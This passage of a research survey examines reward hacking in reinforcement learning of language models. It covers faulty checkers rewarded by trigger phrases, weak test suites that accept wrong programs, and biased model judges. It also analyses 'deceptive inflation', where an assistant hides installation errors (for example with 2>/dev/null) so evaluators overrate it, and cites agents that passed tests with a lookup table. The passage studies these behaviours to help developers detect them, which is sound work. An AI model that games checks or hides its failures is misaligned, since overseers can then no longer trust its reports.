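Here *S*ₜ is the set of sampled outputs that contain the trigger, and *A**(*y*ᵢ) is the normalized score that GRPO would give an output if the checker were correct. Suppose one of four answers to a question is right. The right answer has a normalized score of +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. A trigger in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58 on this question, while a trigger only in wrong answers has −0.58. The conditional advantage therefore shows whether outputs with the trigger are better or worse than average before the fault has any effect.

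They then trained OLMo against dozens of checkers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase (a token is a word or part of one). The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its outputs. Four runs illustrate the outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
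| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the trained model repeated those instructions over and over without answering. "To the result" fits naturally into a worked sum, so the model went on solving sums but stopped improving. The other two phrases were rarer. "Add the first" tended to occur in correct solutions, so it became more common as the model learned to solve sums, and then it held training back as "to the result" did. "Let me verify" tended to occur in wrong solutions, and it disappeared before rewarding it could have much effect.

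The phrase displaced correct answers even though it started in only 12.8% of outputs and correct answers were slightly more common. This is probably because the same phrase earns the reward on every question, whereas each sum has its own answer. In the general form of Shang and colleagues' equation, rewarding one output also raises the scores of outputs that share its features. If this also holds across questions, each rewarded use of the phrase makes it more likely on other questions too.

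The checker's overall error rate is a much poorer guide to how well the trained model will turn out. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss checker to accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. The new checkers made fewer errors on any given set of answers, but the models trained with them ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided tolerance probably taught the policy to aim too high or too low, while the original checker at least rewarded answers for being close to the right one.

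Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a collapse than for preventing one. To calculate it, a developer must know the trigger and have correct verdicts on a sample of outputs, and a developer who has both could usually repair the checker instead. The evidence is also limited to a single task, with one run per phrase.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict the outcome of training from the checker alone. Their policy explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by citing features of the request, such as the user's role. The program is small enough to calculate exactly which features mattered. One faulty checker rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite more and more features. The checker's score ended at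 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The policy exploited checkers that ranked explanations badly and scored them too high. Checkers that ranked badly but scored too low, including those with random noise, weakened the training signal. This could be just as harmful, since the true score ended at 0.641 under the heaviest noise. But the checker's own score was also low in that run, so a developer would have noticed a problem.

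The audit predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The damage from the exploited checker was 0.218 in the original setup and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs on a second setup. Some of the prepared explanations had too many features, so Arunkumar and colleagues had already thought of the exploit that the policy later found. An audit of this kind could miss an exploit that its designers hadn't imagined.

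### Occasional access to a correct checker

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use a cheap, faulty checker for most steps and a correct one occasionally. For the faults that caused a plateau, using the correct checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the faulty checker rewarded the word "python", that schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the correct checker at every second step.

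In most cases the policy kept the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers. From then on the faulty checker accepted every answer, so all further learning came from the steps with the correct checker. Those occasional steps restored most of the accuracy, but the policy kept using the trigger and the faulty checker's verdicts remained uninformative.

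Moya and colleagues used correct verdicts more directly. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and added a term to each update that made the wrong answers they found less likely. Accuracy in those runs reached 95.2%. Penalizing known errors directly may work better than alternating checkers, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and this exploit was unusually uniform.

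Both remedies bring in outside information about correctness. Everitt and colleagues' robot needed this information, and Moya and colleagues prove that a developer also needs it if they know in advance only that the checker rejects no correct answers. Even the full record of training, with every output, score and gradient, would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong.

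### Training against judging models

Arithmetic checkers with planted keywords are artificial, but similar failures occur with language model judges, which many developers now use. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the output, and noise. To make the bias visible, they added a bonus to a judging model's score whenever an answer had a chosen stylistic feature, and tracked the score without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight such settings, with four features on each of two datasets.

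In six of the eight runs, the policy took up the feature, and the score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. Within each dataset, the policy first exploited the features that had most often accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps, much as "add the first" spread alongside correct sums. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two remaining features were too rare for the policy to find. Six runs are little evidence for a pattern in timing, and the score that Wang and colleagues treat as clean comes from another model with its own biases.

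*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a training collapse that nobody had caused deliberately. The team fine-tuned a small model to recheck maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognized from 49% to 62%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. When the team used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, its rewards matched those based on GPT-4o's judgments, their stand-in for the true reward, for about 450 iterations. Then the model's rewards surged while the GPT-4o rewards fell steeply, and training collapsed. The version without fine-tuning was less accurate on the fixed set, but its rewards stayed close to the GPT-4o rewards throughout training. The policy trained with it also reached a higher peak accuracy, 57.3% compared with 55.6%.

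Judging models don't always fail in this way. Arunkumar and colleagues trained one policy against a judging model that had ranked explanations well in their audit. The policy did as well as policies trained on the exact score, but this was a single run.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi lists further collapses. In one study, a model built to score individual reasoning steps was used to reward whole answers, and the policy's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71% to 31%. Measuring a judge's accuracy before training is somewhat useful. In another study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the policy worse, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. But this measurement covers only the outputs in the test set, which may include none of those the policy discovers during training. In a third study, five of ten training runs collapsed even though all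 ten used the same kind of judge and the same maths dataset, so nobody could have predicted from the judge's initial error rate which runs would fail.

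## Test suites that repeatedly accept the same wrong programs

Suppose a policy has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the test suite tries the function on three lists that all happen to be in rising order. A program that returns the last number passes every time. The suite accepts this wrong program because it has too few tests, not because someone planted a trigger, as someone did in the arithmetic experiments.

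Errors like this get into real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 solutions from one software agent's training data and found that 19.4% had passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix.

### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang measured the effect on training by comparing two sets of runs that differed only in the tests. Both trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In one set, the rewards came from MBPP's own tests, about three per task. In the other, they came from the roughly 105 extra tests per task that a later project, MBPP+, generated automatically. Each set had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then tested the models on 292 other problems, always with the larger suites. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and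 the largest loss that would count as acceptable.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others on the held-out problems. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. Two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, also stayed within the limit.

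Neither arm improved much with training, though. The Qwen models gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the MBPP gain, so the experiment rules out a large absolute loss but not a noticeable one relative to the gain.

The average could also hide damage on particular tasks. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were weak, the arm with the weak tests ended 1.60 points behind, while the other 81 MBPP tasks showed practically no difference. This result justifies little more than a further look, because Zhang made the comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60% of the gap, and the gap reversed with the deepseek model.

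### What the weak tests rewarded

In the Qwen runs, 2,821 programs earned a reward from the weak tests and then failed the extra ones. Some of these programs were correct but failed because the extra tests also have faults. For example, one task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. Its reference solution has a bug, and 48 of the 102 extra tests require the wrong answers it produces. For "Aaa", the expected output is 0, although the right answer is 1.

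Zhang therefore examined all 2,821 programs and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on a few tasks. Earlier rounds of the same check gave 68.84% and 59.91%, and the figure fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The Llama figure in the table below was checked the least and may be too high for the same reason.

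| Model | Correlation of the audit with later rewarded errors | Share of rewarded errors that were genuinely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 47.6% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 62.8% |

The audit in the middle column takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward the most errors, and adjusting for the difficulty of the tests barely changed the correlation (0.79). On the training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Half of all rewarded errors came from 18 tasks, so a developer could remove many of these errors by repairing a few test suites. With only 16 samples per task,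 however, the audit missed faults in 74 other tasks that programs written during training later exposed.

A similar audit works for language models that act as judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give 14 known junk answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", at various low rates. For each junk answer, they multiplied how often the policy gave it by how often the judge accepted it. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the junk answer with the highest product was the first to increase sharply. The junk answer with the highest acceptance rate was first in only 6.

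Zhang's audit also accounts for both factors, since it finds a gap in the tests only if the model writes wrong programs that pass because of it. But both audits describe the policy at the start of training. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a junk answer that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one later in training.

### Old mistakes or new ones

Weak tests could inflate the reward in two ways. The untrained model may already write wrong programs that pass, in which case the tests select them for reward. Or the policy may learn to exploit the tests, by writing such programs more often or by finding new ones. If the policy learns to exploit them, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong should rise during training.

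Zhang found no such rise. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share was also flat with Llama and fell with deepseek. In a second preregistered experiment, Zhang trained the deepseek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per arm, and again found no growth. The deepseek runs could have detected a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps. The Llama runs were much less sensitive and would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

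The other evidence for selection is exploratory: Zhang did not commit to the analysis in advance. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 of the genuinely wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a single program that passed the weak tests. Zhang also searched fresh samples from the untrained models for the characteristic wrong outputs that kept recurring on 11 tasks. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the output was at least as common before training as after it, among samples that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Other ways of averaging give 7 or 10 tasks.

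This comparison is weaker than it looks because, by Zhang's own account, most of the rejected programs on at least five of the 11 tasks were correct, were merely slow, or failed on a case that the task didn't specify. For those tasks, the comparison mainly shows that the untrained models already wrote programs that the extra tests wrongly reject. It also covers only the mix of outputs among the errors, so it can't show whether training made errors more frequent overall. We have to rely on the flat trends for that.

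The errors didn't grow, even though GRPO rewards them, because a group often contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, and the update doesn't favour either. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only wrong programs. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard questions, where such groups are common. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, its normalized score is +2.65, compared with +1 if half of them pass.

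The most likely explanation is that the runs were too short for any one mistake to earn much reward. The 2,821 errors were about 9% of the programs in the Qwen arm with the weak tests, which implies about 32,000 programs, or 800 groups of eight per run. Each run therefore covered each of the 250 tasks only about three times and produced about 26 programs per task. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, a junk answer was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began. A junk answer can earn rewards on every question, whereas the program that returns the last number in a list earns them on only one task. Doubling the run to 800 steps makes little difference.

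Zhang claims the flat trend only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and a few visits per task.

### Where exploitation did grow

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran a very similar comparison and got the opposite result. Their policy reads descriptions of trains and must find the rule that determines which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". A checker that only tests whether each train gets the right label will also accept a plain list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker first renames the trains, so the rule still works but the list fails. They trained Olmo-3-7B against each checker for about 500 steps. When they trained with the lenient checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the lenient score kept climbing while the strict one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points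 out of 10. When they trained with the strict checker, there was almost no gap.

As in Zhang's study, nothing differed between the runs except the checker. The difference is that listing the trains works on every task.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) deliberately left exploits open in a test program. One was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems, its pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 0.86, while its true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Longer training can also do harm without planted exploits or test suites. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on a weak judging model's scores did best on an outside medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by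 step 450. A policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

The evidence on whether larger models exploit tests more is mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that larger models and models specialized in coding were more vulnerable. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of exploiting the tests on HumanEval rose from 4% to 41%. But on the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues counted 4 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks for GPT-5 and 368 for GPT-5 nano, its smallest version. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer raised its count from 0 to more than 80.

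*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also found that stronger models did better. The researchers tested finished coding agents on large projects with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but weaker models' scores dropped more on the hidden ones. For every tenfold increase in code, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points at the 90th percentile of runs. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes failures by agents that tried to build the whole system. In at least one clear case of reward hacking, a "compiler" was really a 2,900-line table of the test inputs.

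Wrong programs can also make up more of what passes without any training, if a developer samples many programs and keeps one that passes. Suppose 60% of attempts at an easy task are correct and 2% are wrong but pass, while 1% of attempts at a hard task are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. With one attempt at each task, 9% of the programs that pass are wrong. With up to 50 attempts at each, stopping at the first pass, 40% are wrong, because most of the extra attempts go to the hard task, where four in five passing programs are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that false positives limit the accuracy of this method and that the best number of attempts is often small.

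Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared selection and training directly, using a judging model without an answer key. Training a policy on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate on school maths problems from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. The same inflation appeared in code and competition maths when Zhou selected the highest-scoring of several answers without any training.

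None of these experiments trained a large model for a long time on ordinary test suites that are merely incomplete. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies for agents that work on long coding tasks, where SpecBench suggests the gaps would be widest.

### Whether the policy induces these errors

Under the intervention test, a weak suite's errors depend on which program the policy submits. If a suite for finding the largest number in a list uses only lists in rising order, a program that returns the last number passes and one that returns the first fails, though both are wrong. On this reading, a policy can induce every false positive of an incomplete suite.

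The argument against is that the two programs compute different things, and it seems odd to call that a difference in presentation. New comments or variable names would not change the verdict. The mistake also existed before training, and it passes because whoever wrote the tests left something out. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that ordinary false positives "arise passively" from gaps in the tests, and reserves the term reward hacking for an agent that actively exploits a leak, for example by finding the official fix on the internet.

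Gupta and Joshi go too far when they also put Zhang's case among the errors that a policy cannot exploit. A few hundred rewards per run, spread thinly over many tasks, don't show that training could never reinforce these errors.

A policy can induce errors in a weak test suite, but it does not always do so. In Zhang's runs, the share of these errors was the same at the end of training as at the start, so the policy did not induce more of them. The policy did induce more in the train puzzles. A developer can tell whether this is happening only by scoring the policy's programs with better tests throughout training.

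## An assistant that hides its error messages

In some tasks, the policy decides what the evaluator sees. A person who asks an AI assistant to install software usually judges the work from a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of that log. On Linux, adding `2>/dev/null` to a command sends its error messages to a device that discards them. If the installation fails, the log then shows no sign of it. If the evaluator scores the work too highly as a result, the policy has induced that error, because hiding the messages changed the log without changing the outcome.

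*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Such partial views are already common. For example, when ChatGPT searches the internet, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it read.

### What the evaluator sees and believes

In the model, an episode *s* is everything that happens during one task, such as "drivers installed, second package failed, error hidden". Its *true return* *G*(*s*) is the sum of the true rewards along the way. The evaluator sees only an *observation* *O*(*s*), here the log, and different episodes can produce the same log. The evaluator knows this and forms a *belief* *B*(*s*′ | *o*), the probability that episode *s*′ lies behind log *o*. The *apparent return* of an episode is the return that the evaluator expects after seeing its log:

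*G*ₒ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) · *G*(*s*′), summed over all episodes *s*′.

Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces gives the policy's true value *V* and its apparent value *V*ₒ.

The evaluator compares logs in pairs and prefers a log whose expected return is higher by *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*kd*)), where *k* measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better log. This formula can be inverted, so enough comparisons reveal every difference in expected return. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the whole episode, so it attributes these differences to the episodes themselves. Lang and colleagues show that if comparisons are unlimited and each episode always produces the same log, standard RLHF learns *G*ₒ up to a constant. Training then maximizes *V*ₒ instead of *V*.

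The model generously assumes that the evaluator understands everything in the log, wants the right outcome and has no biases about style. Real people can also misjudge what is in plain view, for instance after reading a misleading argument. The model leaves out this kind of error, as well as assistants that describe their own work to the evaluator.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant attempts an installation that succeeds 40% of the time. The log contains only errors, so a successful installation leaves it empty. A success is worth 1 and a visible failure −0.8. A hidden failure is worth −1, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the evaluator assigns probability 2/3 to a success and 1/3 to a hidden failure. An empty log therefore has an apparent return of 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−1) = 0.33.

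If the assistant hides its failures, no log contains an error message and its apparent value is 0.33. Its true value is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · (−1) = −0.20. If it shows its failures, 60% of the logs contain an error message. Its apparent value is then 0.4 · 0.33 + 0.6 · (−0.8) = −0.35, and its true value is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · (−0.8) = −0.08. Training on apparent value therefore selects the policy that hides failures, although its true value is 0.12 lower.

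A more suspicious evaluator would help only if it put the probability of success at 10% or lower when it saw a silent log. Above that, a silent log still scores higher than a visible failure.

Hiding failures also removes the incentive to get better at installing software. Once every log is silent, the apparent value is 0.33 whether 40% or 5% of installations succeed, so training stalls, much as it did with the near-miss arithmetic checker.

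### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into two quantities. The *overestimation error* of an episode is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not:

*E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G*ₒ(*s*) − *G*(*s*)).

The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return falls short:

*E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*ₒ(*s*)).

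In the example, the evaluator scores a hidden failure 1.33 too high and a success 0.67 too low. The table gives the averages for each policy.

| | Shows failures | Hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value | −0.35 | 0.33 |
| True value | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average underestimation | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher. A policy that hides failures meets this definition when the reference is the policy that shows them. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, only that the evaluator holds more flattering false beliefs and the policy scores better.

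A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. It gives the evaluator a fuller picture of its good work, which would be a good thing if it didn't reduce the true value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail. The advisor learns more about the work, but the extra time would have been better spent on planning.

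Their main result, Theorem 4.5, concerns a policy that maximizes true value and another that maximizes apparent value, when neither maximizes both. If a given episode always produces the same log, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

The proof is short. An episode cannot be both overestimated and underestimated, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ always equals *G*ₒ − *G*. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

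average *E*⁺ − average *E*⁻ = *V*ₒ − *V*.

For the policy that hides failures, the equation is 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.33 + 0.20. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises *V*ₒ and lowers *V*, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Overestimation that rises along with *V*ₒ is deceptive inflation, and underestimation that falls along with *V* is overjustification.

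The same identity holds for an evaluator who passes or fails answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, average overestimation is the share of outputs that are false positives, and average underestimation is the share that are false negatives. In the earlier confident-tone example, the 15-point rise in approval came from a 12-point increase in false positives and a 3-point decrease in false negatives.

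The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it describes the form a failure must take, but not how often failures occur or how severe they are. Overestimation alone is not a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues construct a case where the best policy also looks best, yet the evaluator overestimates it because its result looks the same as a better result. In another case, training picks a policy that is better than it looks but still far from the best.

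### Installing CUDA and NumPy

In the main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA adds another 10. A visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + *r*, where *r* is the extra penalty for hiding it. Successes always appear in the log here, so if the log contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

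Let *h* be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log. Hiding a failure then lowers the evaluator's estimate of the reward by *h* · (5 + *r*), while showing it lowers the estimate by 5, so standard RLHF trains the assistant to hide failures whenever *h* is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that the log hides a failure for training to favour showing failures.

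Strong suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one third, the assistant should stop after the drivers. But stopping produces the log that makes the evaluator suspicious, so when *h* is above 83%, standard RLHF trains the assistant to attempt the installation and show any errors. At a 10% chance of success, this overjustification lowers true value by 3.5 points on average. When the evaluator is less suspicious, the assistant attempts the installation and hides any errors. It never learns to stop, because an attempt with hidden errors either visibly succeeds or produces the same log as stopping.

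In the second example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log normally contains only errors, but the assistant can turn on detailed output, which confirms a successful installation but slightly annoys the user. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the evaluator thinks the assistant either installed it without detailed output or skipped it.

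The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but standard RLHF never trains the assistant to do this. Skipping the installation always produces a silent log, whereas a quiet installation produces one only if it works. An evaluator who trusts silence enough therefore trains the assistant to skip NumPy, while one who trusts it less trains the assistant to turn on the detailed output. If installation has a 50% chance of success and the extra output carries a penalty of 1, the trained policy changes at 30% trust. Compared with a quiet installation, skipping then loses 2 points of true value, and installing with detailed output loses half a point.

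Lang and colleagues simulated both examples using artificial evaluators with preset beliefs. They varied the beliefs and the penalties, fitted a reward for each state to the evaluators' choices, and calculated the policy that maximized it. The policy switched exactly where the formula predicts in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. These simulations confirm the calculations, but they included no language model or people, so they don't show how common such behaviour is in practice.

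### An evaluator who knows the policy

An evaluator who knows that the assistant hides all its failures and that 60% of installations fail should put little trust in a silent log. Lang and colleagues agree, and prove that apparent value equals true value for an evaluator who knows the policy and the environment exactly and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Such an evaluator could even score the policy correctly without looking at any logs, by calculating its expected return. Lang and colleagues consider this evaluator unrealistic, and none of their other results depend on it.

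In the worked example, a silent log from the assistant that hides failures means success only 40% of the time, so this ideal evaluator would score it at 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · (−1) = −0.20. That score is correct on average, but because successes and failures both receive it, the evaluator underestimates each success by 1.2 and overestimates each failure by 0.8. For the assistant that shows its failures, a silent log always means success and scores 1, and the assistant's apparent value of −0.08 is also correct. An ideal evaluator comparing the two policies as wholes would choose the one that shows failures.

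But RLHF scores individual outputs rather than whole policies. Suppose the assistant hides half of its failures and the ideal evaluator accounts for this. Then 70 of every 100 installations leave a silent log, 40 of them successes and 30 hidden failures, and the evaluator scores each silent log at 0.14. A failure that the assistant shows still gets −0.8, so hiding it raises its score. This remains true until the assistant hides every failure, because a silent log never scores below −0.20. The evaluator's scores stay right on average throughout, but the true value falls from −0.08 when the assistant hides no failures to −0.20 when it hides all of them.

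Economists call this pattern *signal jamming*. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), Holmström describes a manager whose employers judge talent by results, which also depend on effort. The employers expect the manager to work hard and allow for it, so they are not fooled. The manager still has to work hard, because easing off would make him seem less talented. Similarly, an assistant that showed a failure would score lower than one that stayed silent.

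Holmström's employers correctly anticipate how much effort the manager will make. A reward model usually doesn't account for the policy's later behaviour, because developers fit it to judgements of an earlier policy and then often keep it fixed. Suppose an ideal evaluator makes those judgements while the assistant still shows all its failures. Silent logs then correctly score 1. If the reward model keeps that score during training, the assistant learns to hide failures and the judgements, though correct when made, become out of date. The assistant's apparent value rises to 1 while its true value falls to −0.20.

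### When silence gives a failure away

Economic theory also describes conditions under which hiding bad news doesn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, consider a seller who knows the quality of a product and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent. The seller of the best product will prove its quality. Buyers then know that a silent seller doesn't have the best product, so the seller of the second-best does better by proving its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn, until buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst product and sellers gain nothing by staying silent.

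The worked example would unravel in this way if a successful installation could print a confirmation that the assistant couldn't fake. A confirmed success would score 1, so silence could only mean a hidden failure and would score −1. A visible failure scores −0.8, so the assistant would do better to show its failures.

Without such a confirmation, treating silence as the worst outcome adds to the problem. Successful installations are silent too, so they would also score −1, and training would favour visible failures over them.

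The argument also depends on several other conditions that often fail in training. Providing proof may have a downside, as the detailed output does in the NumPy example. The assistant may be silent for an innocent reason, as when it stopped after the drivers. Any program can print "installation complete", so a confirmation proves little unless something outside the assistant's control produces it. In a log of thousands of lines, an evaluator may not notice that anything is missing. Most importantly, the evaluator must grow more suspicious as the sender becomes more selective, but a fixed reward model doesn't change how it scores.

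In some situations, no way of scoring the observations leads to the best policy. In one example, Lang and colleagues give the policy three actions. The first leads to an outcome that the evaluator can identify. The second always leads to a bad outcome. The third usually leads to a good outcome that looks the same as the bad one, but occasionally leads to the identifiable outcome instead. If the evaluator prefers the appearance shared by the good and bad outcomes, training picks the second action, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator prefers the identifiable outcome, training picks the first.

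An evaluator who can do more than score logs could, for instance, start the program to see if it runs. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models the person as a second player with their own actions and observations.

### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Developers can change how they interpret the evaluator's judgements instead of changing what the evaluator sees. In the worked example, the evaluator's choices imply that a silent log seems 1.13 better than a visible failure. Standard RLHF therefore assigns a hidden failure a value 1.13 higher than a visible one. Someone who knows the evaluator's beliefs would conclude only that 2/3 of the value of a success plus 1/3 of the value of a hidden failure is 1.13 more than the value of a visible failure.

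This avoids the false conclusion but leaves one equation with two unknowns, the value of a success and the value of a hidden failure. With a visible failure fixed at −0.8, the evaluator's choices fit the true values of 1 for a success and −1 for a hidden failure, but they also fit 0 for a success and 1 for a hidden failure. A policy trained on the second pair would hide failures and prefer hidden failures to successes. More comparisons of the same logs would not help, since both pairs predict the same choices.

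In general, let **B** be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each episode. The choices determine **B** · *G* up to a constant. Adding any *G*′ with **B** · *G*′ = 0 to the true return would leave every choice the same. Some of these alternatives drop out if the return must be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*:

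ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**,

where ker **B** is the set of return functions that **B** maps to zero, **Γ** turns rewards for states into returns for episodes, and im **Γ** is the set of returns it can produce. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant. If it contains more, some return functions that fit the choices may lead to very bad policies.

They tested this correction in four versions of their two examples. "Suspicion" is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden CUDA failure, and "trust" is the probability it gives to a quiet installation of NumPy.

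| Setting | Best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% succeed, 50% suspicion | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% succeed, 90% suspicion | Stop after drivers | Install, show errors | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% succeed, 90% trust | Install quietly | Skip NumPy | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% succeed, 10% trust | Install quietly | Install with detailed output | Install quietly |

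The NumPy example is unambiguous, so the correction works. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The choices therefore determine only an average value for success with and without suppressed errors, and a return function that gives a large bonus for success with errors suppressed fits them as well as the true one does. Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result in the second row to luck.

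The evaluator may underrate a policy trained with the correction. In the second row, it does so by 5.4 points, because stopping after the drivers looks like a hidden failure. Developers therefore couldn't use the same evaluator to check whether the correction had improved the policy.

The correction also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs accurately. Suppose some logs in the worked example confirm a success, and the developers know a confirmed success is worth the same as a silent one. They can then calculate the value of a hidden failure from the score of a silent log: (0.33 − 2/3 · 1) / (1/3) = −1, which is correct. But if they assume that the evaluator trusts a silent log 60% of the time, when the true figure is 67%, they get (0.33 − 0.6) / 0.4 = −0.67. A hidden failure then seems better than a visible one, and the assistant again learns to hide failures. Lang and colleagues prove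 that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But when policies are close in value, even a modest error can change which one ranks highest.

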